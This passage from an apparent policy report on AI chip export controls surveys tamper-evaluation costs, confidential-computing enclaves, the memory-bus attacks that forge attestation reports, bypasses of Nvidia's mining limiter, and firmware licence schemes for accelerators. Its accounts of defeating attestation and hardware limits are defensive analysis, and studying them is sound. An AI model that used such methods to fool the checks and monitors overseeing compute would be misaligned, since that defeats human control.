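The incentives would be worse for an accelerator that enforces operating licences than for a payment terminal. Merchants don't want their customers robbed, whereas some buyers of a restricted accelerator would prefer a restriction they could remove. The manufacturer wants to keep those buyers and avoid an expensive redesign. If it also chose and paid the laboratory, nobody directly involved in the evaluation would benefit from a strict result. The government that wanted the restriction would have to commission the attacks itself or offer rewards large enough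 to attract independent teams.

### The cost of one device and the cost of ten thousand

A certificate means that a laboratory examined a particular version of a product, on a particular date, against a written list of requirements, and found no reason to fail it. This is useful because it rules out products with no serious protection and gives the vendor a certification to lose. It does not establish whether the requirements cover the information that needs protecting, and payment terminals show that such a gap can have serious consequences.

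A more important limitation for export control is that Visa's threshold was a cost per terminal and a Common Criteria score describes an attack on one target. This is a sensible measure for card terminals, because a criminal who bugs one terminal can collect thousands of cards. But a state with a warehouse of smuggled accelerators needs most of them to work, so the relevant measure is the cost per usable chip once the state's engineers have learned the method.

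That cost has a part that the state pays once and a part that it pays for every chip. Suppose that developing the attack costs F, that each attempt costs m in labour and materials, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that a failed attempt triggers a tamper response that destroys a chip worth V. Each success then takes 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p fail. For N working chips, the average cost of unlocking each one is

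F/N + m/p + V(1 − p)/p

The table uses invented figures: $20 million to develop the attack, $500 per attempt and $30,000 for a chip.

| Working chips wanted | Cost per chip if 80% of attempts succeed | Cost per chip if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,008,125 | $20,031,000 |
| 100 | $208,125 | $231,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,125 | $33,000 |

An evaluator who considers a single device sees only the first row, where the attack costs $20 million and the chip appears very secure. Across ten thousand chips, with an 80% success rate, the attack adds only about a third to the price of each chip. A state that could not buy the chips legally might well pay that.

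The success rate hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row it matters more than the development budget. With ten thousand chips, doubling the development cost would add $2,000 per chip, while cutting the success rate from 80% to 50% would add nearly $23,000. A designer worried about fleets should therefore focus more on making every later attempt risky than on making the first attack expensive. One way would be to vary the protection from chip to chip, so that practice on one is less useful on the next.

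Petrie's off-switch design is meant to withstand a billion-dollar project, which could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Defeating 10,000 devices that actually met Visa's $25,000 threshold would cost $250 million, even if the cost per device never fell, and the project could afford that. The threshold was reasonable for protecting a shop's customers from thieves, but it is much too low for an off-switch on AI chips.

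An evaluation for export control would have to report separately the cost of developing an attack, the cost of each repetition and how often the attack fails. Measuring the failure rate means attacking many units and losing some of them, which is much more expensive with accelerators than with $20 terminals.

### Tamper specifications for AI hardware

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, has guidance on tamper protection for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. It recommends protecting the compute cores and the accelerator's memory as well as the small part of the chip that stores keys, because a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them. The draft leaves the choice of sensors and responses to each organisation's assessment of its threats, and suggests that the response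 may include zeroization. It also recommends that chip makers guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because a backdoor added at the factory could bypass all the other protections.

These objectives are not yet specific enough for a laboratory to test against. The draft does tell organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, for example by checking that memory isolation works, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These checks leave the chip intact, whereas testing a tamper response would require physically tampering with it.

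The drafters set a FIPS 140-3 level only for the encryptors that protect traffic between sites. They require at least Level 3 and list as an open question whether that is sufficient against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Their doubt is reasonable because Level 3 requires a tamper response only at covers and doors, although the encryptors would sit inside guarded buildings.

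*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026 (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), addresses this gap by proposing a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation with them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would combine the enclosure of a security module with the computing power of a GPU. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among the agenda's priorities. The agenda treats FIPS 140-3 as a foundation, but notes that the standard's designers did not explicitly include state attackers in its scope. It calls for new specifications that add active intrusion detection, zeroization, hardened enclosures, and defences against attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

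Several of these features are already in Level 4, and IBM has sold cards with most of them since the 1990s. There is no standard for testing them against an attacker with a state's skills and budget, in a device as large and hot as an accelerator. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states needs another 18 months to four years of development. They expect the complete module to take several years.

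Both documents are about preventing model theft. A thief may need to open only one device, so the right measure is how hard it is to attack a single device. The owner of the hardware is on the defenders' side. A specification for chips that enforce export rules would have to assume a hostile owner and measure how hard it is to repeat the attack across a fleet.

It would also need competent testers. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced state, so an ordinary laboratory could not credibly certify a chip against one. They suggest that governments run such tests on AI companies, drawing on intelligence about what real attackers can do. For audits of AI companies in general, they recommend rotating the assessors and keeping auditing separate from consultancy. The terminal researchers had raised much the same concern about independence in 2008.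 Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and, as the paper discloses, could profit if others adopt the recommendations. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether that interest had influenced the paper.

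## Server enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia under physical attack

IBM's cards and the payment terminals are small, slow machines that guard keys and PINs. Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell servers that are closer to a protected accelerator, because they keep a customer's data and code secret while processing them at nearly full speed. The industry calls this confidential computing. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), or secure enclaves, which are regions of a processor meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's operator. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, customers have used enclaves to train proprietary AI models, process confidential cryptocurrency transactions and protect encrypted chats.

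These enclaves rely entirely on encryption and signatures for protection. They have no mesh, tamper battery or sealed case, so a technician can open the server to replace a memory module and the enclave will not react.

### How the parts fit together

A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines, each a piece of software that behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them, and on an ordinary server it can read and change everything in their memory. So can anyone who controls it, such as a cloud company's administrator or a hacker. AMD designed SEV-SNP and Intel designed TDX to prevent this.

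Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's version. A small separate processor on the same chip starts before the main cores and creates a random encryption key for each virtual machine. It loads the key into the memory controller, which encrypts the virtual machine's private data on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never has the key, but it could still do damage by moving or swapping encrypted blocks. The hardware therefore also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and checks it on every relevant access.

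Attestation gives the customer evidence that this protection is active. While a virtual machine loads, the small processor computes a fingerprint of the machine's contents, page by page. Each step includes the result of the previous one, so changing a single byte or swapping two pages changes the fingerprint. The processor then signs a report containing the final fingerprint, the chip's identity and its firmware versions. The signing key is derived from the firmware version numbers and secrets that AMD fused into the chip at the factory. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. A nonce in the request shows that the report is new.

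Intel's TDX works in much the same way, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel's attestation keys sit in main memory while in use, so only encryption protects them from somebody who can reach the memory modules. On AMD's chips, the small processor signs the reports itself. This difference later helped attackers against Intel's design.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works with TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the system encrypts its links to the CPU and to other GPUs. The GPU also signs its own report. But it takes its programs and data from a virtual machine on the CPU, so a genuine GPU does little to protect them if the operator can read that virtual machine. The customer therefore checks reports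 from both chips, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of evidence has passed verification.

Asad and Grunseid also measured how much an enclave slowed a server with eight B200 GPUs. With good settings, a trained language model ran about 1 to 3% slower, and training on all eight GPUs ran 10 to 13% slower because the traffic between them was encrypted. These slowdowns are modest, and an enclave needs no sealed case that would obstruct the cooling or the cables, so it is a natural starting point for anybody who wants to verify what accelerators are doing.

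### What the vendors promise

AMD's SEV-SNP guarantees that the hypervisor cannot read a virtual machine's memory or alter it without detection, and that a remote customer can check which software started. It does not guarantee that the virtual machine will keep running, since whoever operates the server can switch it off.

SEV-SNP also does not cover physical attacks. According to Asad and colleagues, its threat model (the attackers and attacks a design has to resist) excludes interfering with the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory), disturbing the supply voltage and opening the chip package. SEV-SNP's security depends on whoever houses the running server not doing any of these things. The same company usually houses the server and operates the hypervisor, so the customer trusts it with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. One reason to treat the two differently is that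 a hacker can misuse a hypervisor remotely, while a physical attack requires somebody at the rack.

Intel set a similar limit in 2021. Intel (2025) says that the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities".

Descriptions of the technology can be broader than this. Asad and Grunseid list "someone with physical access" among the people who could read a customer's data on an ordinary server, and write that confidential computing closes the gap. Asad also co-wrote the same company's primer on SEV-SNP, released the same month, which excludes invasive physical attacks. Both statements are defensible, because encryption does protect data from a technician who walks off with a memory module. But a regulator who read only the broader one would overestimate what an attestation report proves.

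### Four attacks on server memory

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory. All four require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Published | Memory | Equipment | Time | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | $50 | Brief access | Access to memory that Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP protect |
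| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Intel attestation keys, secrets from AMD virtual machines, a way past Nvidia's GPU attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Minutes to install | A victim's memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX, interference with AMD virtual machines |

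SGX is an older Intel system that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM and WireTap affected only older servers, which use DDR4 memory rather than its successor, DDR5. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

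The TEE.fail attack works on current hardware. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract signing keys from Intel machines, some of them fully updated and in good standing, according to The Hacker News (2025). With such a key, they could forge attestation reports. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to the Ritual essay.

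The researchers defeated Nvidia's protection without breaking its chip. They explain in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* that Nvidia's scheme uses the CPU's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, so a forged report from the CPU also breaks the GPU's attestation. An attacker could run AI workloads without an enclave while the customer's checks still passed.

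DDRop came eleven months later. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly labour. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one short visit to the machine. The rest of the attack runs in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it was the first attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory in this way, whereas TEE.fail had only observed the traffic. The team has released its designs and code, so other attackers can skip the development work.

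On Intel TDX in its default setting, the DDRop team read another customer's private memory and then restored everything, leaving the victim's virtual machine running with its attestation status unchanged. The team also got its own virtual machine, which could contain any software, to pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's stricter optional setting, which adds cryptographic integrity checks, would protect the other customer's data but doesn't stop attackers from forging attestation reports for their own virtual machines.

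### Encrypted memory that may be out of date

The attacks exploit related weaknesses in how these processors encrypt memory. The encrypted data depends on the key, the original data and the address, but not on when the processor wrote it. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted version is identical both times, and an observer can learn from the repetition. Sakurai traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to this property.

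An old encrypted value still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot check whether it is reading the latest version. Engineers call a guarantee that data is current "freshness", and DDRop exploits the lack of it. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Stronger encryption would not help, because the attacker does not need to read the data.

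### The case for relying on guarded buildings

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap and Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer attack does not change Intel's position. Intel advises people who rely on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected.

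Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the vendors were right to exclude physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access by definition. The vendors have the stronger case on what they formally promised, but the researchers are right that many customers bought the technology for protection it does not fully provide.

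For most of those customers, the data centre's physical security makes up much of the difference. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of this, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results. Several people would probably know, and any of them could talk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's multibillion-dollar business. A cloud company would be foolish to take that risk when it has little to gain from stealing from a single customer.

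De Meulemeester and colleagues list remaining gaps in this defence: rogue technicians, tampering with memory modules during shipping, and governments that compel a data centre to give them access. A strong perimeter makes each of these harder, but an attacker who gets past it needs only $159 and a few minutes to carry out the attack.

### When the owner is the suspect

Under export control, the suspected attacker may own the data centre and employ the guards. Such an owner can move a server to a workshop for a week, so it makes no difference whether the attack takes 15 minutes or 45, or whether the equipment would look suspicious to a passing technician. A whistleblower could still report the attack, but that risk would worry a commercial firm more than a government running its own facility.

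The owner of a restricted accelerator also wants a false report about its own machine, not somebody else's data as an ordinary thief would. DDRop still allows that kind of forgery under Intel's stricter setting, so the best protection now available for cloud customers is of little use to a regulator.

Repeating the attack across a fleet costs little. If one $159 device per server is enough, an owner with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, would need 1,250 devices. These would cost $198,750, or about $20 per accelerator. At 15 minutes per server, installing them would take one technician about 313 hours, or roughly two months. Visa's cost threshold for a single card terminal was $25,000.

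An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, because a server enclave has no tamper response that would destroy the chip. One of the DDRop results, for example, works in only about half of attempts.

Some attestation reports are still useful despite these results. The TEE.fail attack forged the CPU's part of the evidence, using keys taken from the CPU. A regulator who asked only which firmware a GPU was running could use the GPU's own signed report, which depends on a different key. To learn what the owner was using the GPU for, such as training a particular kind of model, the regulator would need evidence about the software on the CPU, and the owner can forge that evidence.

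### Revocation and patching after the fact

IBM's 4770 erases its keys less than a millisecond after it detects a breach. A server enclave does not detect when someone opens the case or adds a component to the memory bus, so somebody has to discover and report the compromise before the vendor can issue new firmware or revoke the affected certificates.

AMD derives its signing keys in a way that lets new firmware restore trust after a software flaw. Each update gives the chip a new key, which an attacker cannot compute from the old one. Customers can then reject reports from any version with a known flaw, which makes a key stolen from that version useless. AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates, which lets customers reject individual chips.

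This machinery is used often, because attackers do not always need to touch the hardware. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software flaw in AMD's server processors. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious host read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same interconnect, which routes the chip's memory traffic. It could also produce valid attestation reports for a compromised system. AMD cannot treat these attacks as out of scope, because SEV-SNP is meant to resist a malicious host. The attacks also mean that physically guarding the servers is not enough to protect them, even if the guards are honest.

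Patching fails if an attacker obtains the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts this secret, the root seed, from Milan, an earlier generation of AMD server processors. Anyone with the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, including the version that fixes the flaw. Asad and colleagues note that a patch now blocks the first step of the attack. An owner who had already extracted the seed could still pass off an unpatched chip as a patched one.

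The weakness in memory encryption has no comparable patch. It lies in the hardware, and the Ritual essay concludes that it will last as long as the machines do. Revoking individual chips works only for those known to be compromised, so it misses owners who cheat undetected. Revoking every vulnerable model would catch them, but honest owners would lose their certificates too. The essay counts every TDX-capable Intel processor since the fourth Xeon Scalable generation as affected.

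Revoking a chip stops customers from trusting its reports, but the chip can still compute. To disable it, a regulator would have to combine revocation with operating licences, so that the authorizer could refuse to renew the chip's licence.

### Granting licences on the strength of a report

Some blockchain networks have already tried admitting machines that produced a valid attestation report and giving them secrets withheld from outsiders. According to the Ritual essay, the WireTap team demonstrated its attack against four such networks. The team used a forged report to join the test version of one of them, Secret Network, and received the seed on which the network relied.

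The team advised networks to require further permission before treating a machine as trusted. According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had such controls or added them. These networks had money at stake and strong reasons to keep admission open. Their use of these controls is better evidence than any vendor's statement of how far attestation can be trusted when strangers own the hardware.

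An authorizer who issued licences based on attestation alone would face the same problem. The owner could forge a report describing a permitted job on a compliant machine, and the authorizer would respond with a genuine licence. The chip would accept the licence because its signature was valid. Tying each report to a registered chip would stop one compromised machine from collecting licences for many others, but the owner could still forge that machine's own report.

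### Repairing the memory encryption

The most direct fix is a freshness check. The processor would record a version number each time it wrote a block of memory and include that number in the encryption. An old block would then fail the check, and writing the same value twice would produce different encrypted data. Intel's original SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, and Sakurai says it resisted this class of attack. Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

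This protection has a large overhead in a server because there is so much memory to cover. One terabyte, for example, contains about 16 billion 64-byte blocks, and an 8-byte version number for each would take up 125 gigabytes, far too much to fit inside the processor. The version numbers would have to go into the same exposed memory as the data, where they would need protection by further version numbers, and so on up to a single record small enough to keep on the chip. If each record covered eight of those below it, there would be about twelve levels. A write could require an update at every level, although storing recently used records on the chip would avoid many of them. The repair would also require new chips, so it would not help with servers that owners already have.

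AMD has taken smaller steps. Its current firmware checks at start-up for one kind of deception about memory addresses and records the check's completion in the attestation report. Battering RAM gets past such a check because its device behaves normally at start-up and begins its attack later (researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). AMD's newer processors can also hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which stops a software attacker from studying it for patterns, but TEE.fail still extracted secrets by observing traffic outside the processor.

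In November 2026 AMD announced chips with a tamper response. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes a second piece of silicon, fitted with sensors, that AMD bonds to the entire back of the main one. If someone tampers with or removes this layer, the chip will not boot. The chips also have improved detectors for disturbances in the supply voltage. They are programmable Versal chips, not server processors. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

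This is a more relevant precedent for a self-disabling accelerator than the enclaves, because the chip stops working entirely rather than only losing its credentials. It is unclear from the announcement whether this can be reversed. The new layer would not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, which both attacked the memory connection outside the chip. It would also be harder to add to a large GPU, where most of the heat leaves through the back of the silicon.

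### Asking the host to vouch for the machine

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, leaves the hardware unchanged and adds evidence about who looks after it. An organisation with well-guarded data centres records the unique identity of each processor it runs and signs a certificate for each one. A customer checks the ordinary attestation report, then checks that the processor's identity matches one of the organisation's certificates. An attacker who has compromised a machine at home cannot pass it off as the organisation's, because even a stolen attestation key is tied to the identity of the processor it came from.

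The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel systems. It also speeds up revocation, because an organisation that discovers a compromised machine can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with a key tied to the provider, but Asad and colleagues note that the key's certificate omits the chip's identity, which an authorizer counting chips would want.

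All of this assumes that the organisation is honest and competent. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. The organisation hosting an export-controlled accelerator may itself be the suspect, in which case a regulator would learn from its certificate only that the suspect vouches for itself.

Somebody else would have to confirm that a given provider holds a given processor, and Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organisations, sends human witnesses to do this. The Ritual essay objects that checking every processor this way does not scale. A witness can also confirm only what was true during the visit, so a regulator could not rule out that the owner installed DDRop's hardware within minutes of the witness leaving. The alliance plans to add continuous monitoring, but it was using only human witnesses when the essay appeared.

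## Limits enforced by firmware, from Nvidia's mining limiter to operating licences

A server enclave reports what software is running, but someone else has to act on the report. A chip can also enforce a limit itself if its manufacturer writes the limit into the firmware or the driver, the program through which a computer sends work to a GPU. Nvidia tried this in 2021 on graphics cards for gamers, and many buyers could make money by defeating the limit.

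### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Most wanted to mine Ethereum, which meant computing hashes, a kind of numerical fingerprint, as fast as possible. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that drivers for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by around 50%. Miners could instead buy a separate line of Nvidia processors without display outputs.

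Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then said, more carefully, that users could not remove it because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware (PC Gamer, *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia itself released a driver for developers and Windows testers, version 470.05, that turned the limiter off in some configurations because it included code from internal development. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver carried the Nvidia signature that the cards checked for and had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to recall it.

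The damage was limited because some of the other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. But Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 would make a profit of around $5 a day, enough to cover its $329 list price in about 66 days.

Nvidia restored the limit in driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May 2021 it also began shipping revised cards whose firmware rejected drivers below a minimum version, a form of rollback protection. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*, gives 466.71 as the minimum for three other models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. A simple comparison of version numbers would still have allowed driver 470.05, and Nvidia disclosed little about how the revised cards worked.

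Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* explained that the limit on those three models applied only to newly made cards, which Nvidia's partners labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards already sold kept their full speed. The owner of an early RTX 3060 could also keep running the leaked driver.

Miners then found ways around the limiter without Nvidia's help. In August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of the full hash rate. Other miners mined two currencies at once, using the capacity the limiter left idle. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that on 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, an RTX 3080 Ti running the software reached 117 million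 hashes per second, compared with 85–88 million before, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia removed the limiter in driver 522.25. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes the magazine's own test, in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining rate for a related currency from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second.

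### What the limiter's failure means for accelerators

Leaving aside Nvidia's own mistake, the limiter delayed a full bypass for about 14 months, a respectable result for a software lock on a consumer product whose owners had the card at home and could make money by bypassing it. Once a bypass existed, though, anyone could download it. In the cost formula for attacking a fleet, the cost per further attempt was close to zero, and a failed attempt destroyed nothing.

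Part of this weakness arose because the limiter had to distinguish mining from everything else a GPU does. Ethereum mining was fairly easy to recognise, because it consists almost entirely of random reads and writes to memory, but miners could still mix it with other work. An operating licence that covers all computation does not have to identify the workload, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build than the mining limiter.

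The leaked driver is a more serious precedent. An accelerator that accepts any firmware with a valid signature will accept a faulty release that the manufacturer has signed, and an owner needs only one such release to escape a limit. Theft is another risk. Early in 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, threatened to publish a way around the limiter unless Nvidia removed it. The security company Venafi reports that the group took firmware and hardware schematics, and that malicious programs signed with stolen Nvidia certificates soon appeared. Venafi describes the certificates being used to sign ordinary software, not GPU firmware, but a thief who obtained the firmware key could sign firmware without the limit, and every chip would accept it.

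Nvidia still uses limits of this kind, now to comply with export rules. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* describes a card for the Chinese market with the same hardware specifications as the unrestricted RTX 5090, except that its rated AI performance is 29% lower. A user on a Chinese forum reported that the card locked itself after about three seconds of certain AI or mining work and would not run alongside other GPUs. That report is weak evidence of how the limit works. But if the full hardware is present, as the specifications suggest, an owner who bypassed the lock would have a card that the export rules were meant to withhold.

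### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold server processors with some features turned off and offered licences to turn them on. The service, Intel On Demand, covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors. The features included circuits that speed up particular jobs, such as moving data or spreading work across the processor. Customers could pay once to activate a feature permanently or pay according to use.

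According to the Linux kernel documentation, the owner writes a certificate and then a licence into memory inside the processor. The hardware uses the certificate to authenticate the licence, changes its configuration and fully activates the feature after a cold reboot. The processor can also produce a certificate that lists its current licences and another that records how much the licensed features have been used.

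Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand Troubleshooting* lists errors an administrator might see. The licence may contain the wrong processor ID, the processor may already have that licence, or the processor may have run out of memory for licences. A licensed accelerator would have to handle all three, so a commercial product already contains much of the basic licensing mechanism it would need.

Intel's customers had little reason to attack On Demand, because they could buy a higher-tier processor if they wanted the extra features, and the main cores worked without a licence. Even a perfect security record would therefore be weak evidence that such a scheme could withstand a buyer who is legally barred from owning the chip. An accelerator would also stop working if its operating licence failed to load, whereas a server whose On Demand licence failed to load still worked.

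Customers objected to the scheme because they felt they were paying twice for circuits already inside the processor. Intel appears to have given up on it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The company removed most of the documentation from its website and, TechSpot reports, archived the supporting software on 10 November 2025.

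### Licences for accelerators

In January 2024, two American research institutes proposed operating licences for AI chips. One proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence.

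In principle, such a module would address the problem of the leaked driver. If the licence check is part of the firmware, a faulty release may omit it, and an owner could keep running that release. A separate module could still require a licence whatever the main firmware did, and could prevent the faulty version from running once a newer one existed. Someone would still have to notify the module of the newer version, and an owner could try to block that message. The authorizer could get around this by putting the minimum version in the next licence.

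The think tank CNAS suggests starting with a firmware update for accelerators bound for countries where smugglers are likely to divert them. Manufacturers would later add tamper evidence and then stronger protection against tampering. CNAS suggests funding the work without public money by having the US Commerce Department promise chip makers access to certain export markets if they build in specified security features.

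RAND's report from the same month considered the counters in an H100. Ansari says that these track arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic to other chips, and that extra logic could compare the counts with a licensed maximum. This would be the cheapest approach because the circuits already exist. Ansari also considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

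### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version of the idea in detail. It needs no new hardware, and Petrie thought manufacturers could deliver it within a year as a firmware update, including to chips they had already sold.

Each licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, an ID for the licence itself, the number of clock cycles it allows and the authorizer's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use.

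The chip then works through these steps:

1. At start-up, secure boot checks the firmware's signature and version.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's local storage. It checks that the chip ID matches, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before and that the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative. It also checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which is part of the firmware.
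3. If it finds no valid licence, the chip reports the problem and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence ID, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to looking for a licence.

The chip ID stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence ID stops them from reusing it on the same chip.

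Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. For a chip running at an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

An owner who slowed the clock to 1 gigahertz could stretch the licence to 11.6 days but would get no more cycles. The licence also has no expiry date, so a chip stored for a year can still use its 6.8 days when somebody turns it on.

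### One-way memory and the number of licences

The chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable, because an owner with access to it could save its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Encrypting or signing the record would not help, because the restored copy would be genuine.

Petrie would instead use spare space in the chip's eFuses, whose bits the chip can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. Rollback protection already depends on this kind of memory. Each new licence has to change at least one bit, so a chip with 100 spare bits can record at most 100 licences. Spread evenly over a five-year life, that is one licence about every 18 days.

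Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. The table below shows how much the number matters, assuming that a thief takes 10,000 chips at a random moment in their current licence and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an H100 in training. For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari notes.

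| Spare bits | Length of each licence | Average time left after a theft | Operations the stolen chips could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 91 days | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 50 | 37 days | 18 days | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 18 days | 9 days | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 300 | 6 days | 3 days | 1.1 × 10^24 |

With only 10 spare bits, the thief could, on average, train a model at three times the EU threshold before the chips stopped. With 100 bits, the thief would get about a third of the way there.

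Restarts make the shortage worse. The meter's reading disappears when the chip loses power, so the chip loses whatever remained of its licence and has to start another. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 100 bits in less than two years, however long its licences were. Issuing longer licences to honest owners would therefore not reduce the number of bits they used.

Petrie proposes an alternative for chips without suitable memory. At each start-up, the chip would create a request containing a nonce, and the authorizer would sign a reply valid only for that request. This removes the limit on the number of licences, but a chip could not restart without contacting the authorizer. If a power cut also took down the data centre's connection, every accelerator would sit idle until somebody restored the connection or took the requests to the authorizer by hand.

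### How long a licence should last

A longer licence gives a thief as much extra time as it gives an honest owner with a broken connection. The owner can often manage with a short licence, because it is only a small file. Petrie suggests that an owner whose chips have no internet connection could send the chips' IDs to the regulator by email or through a web page and load the licences later.

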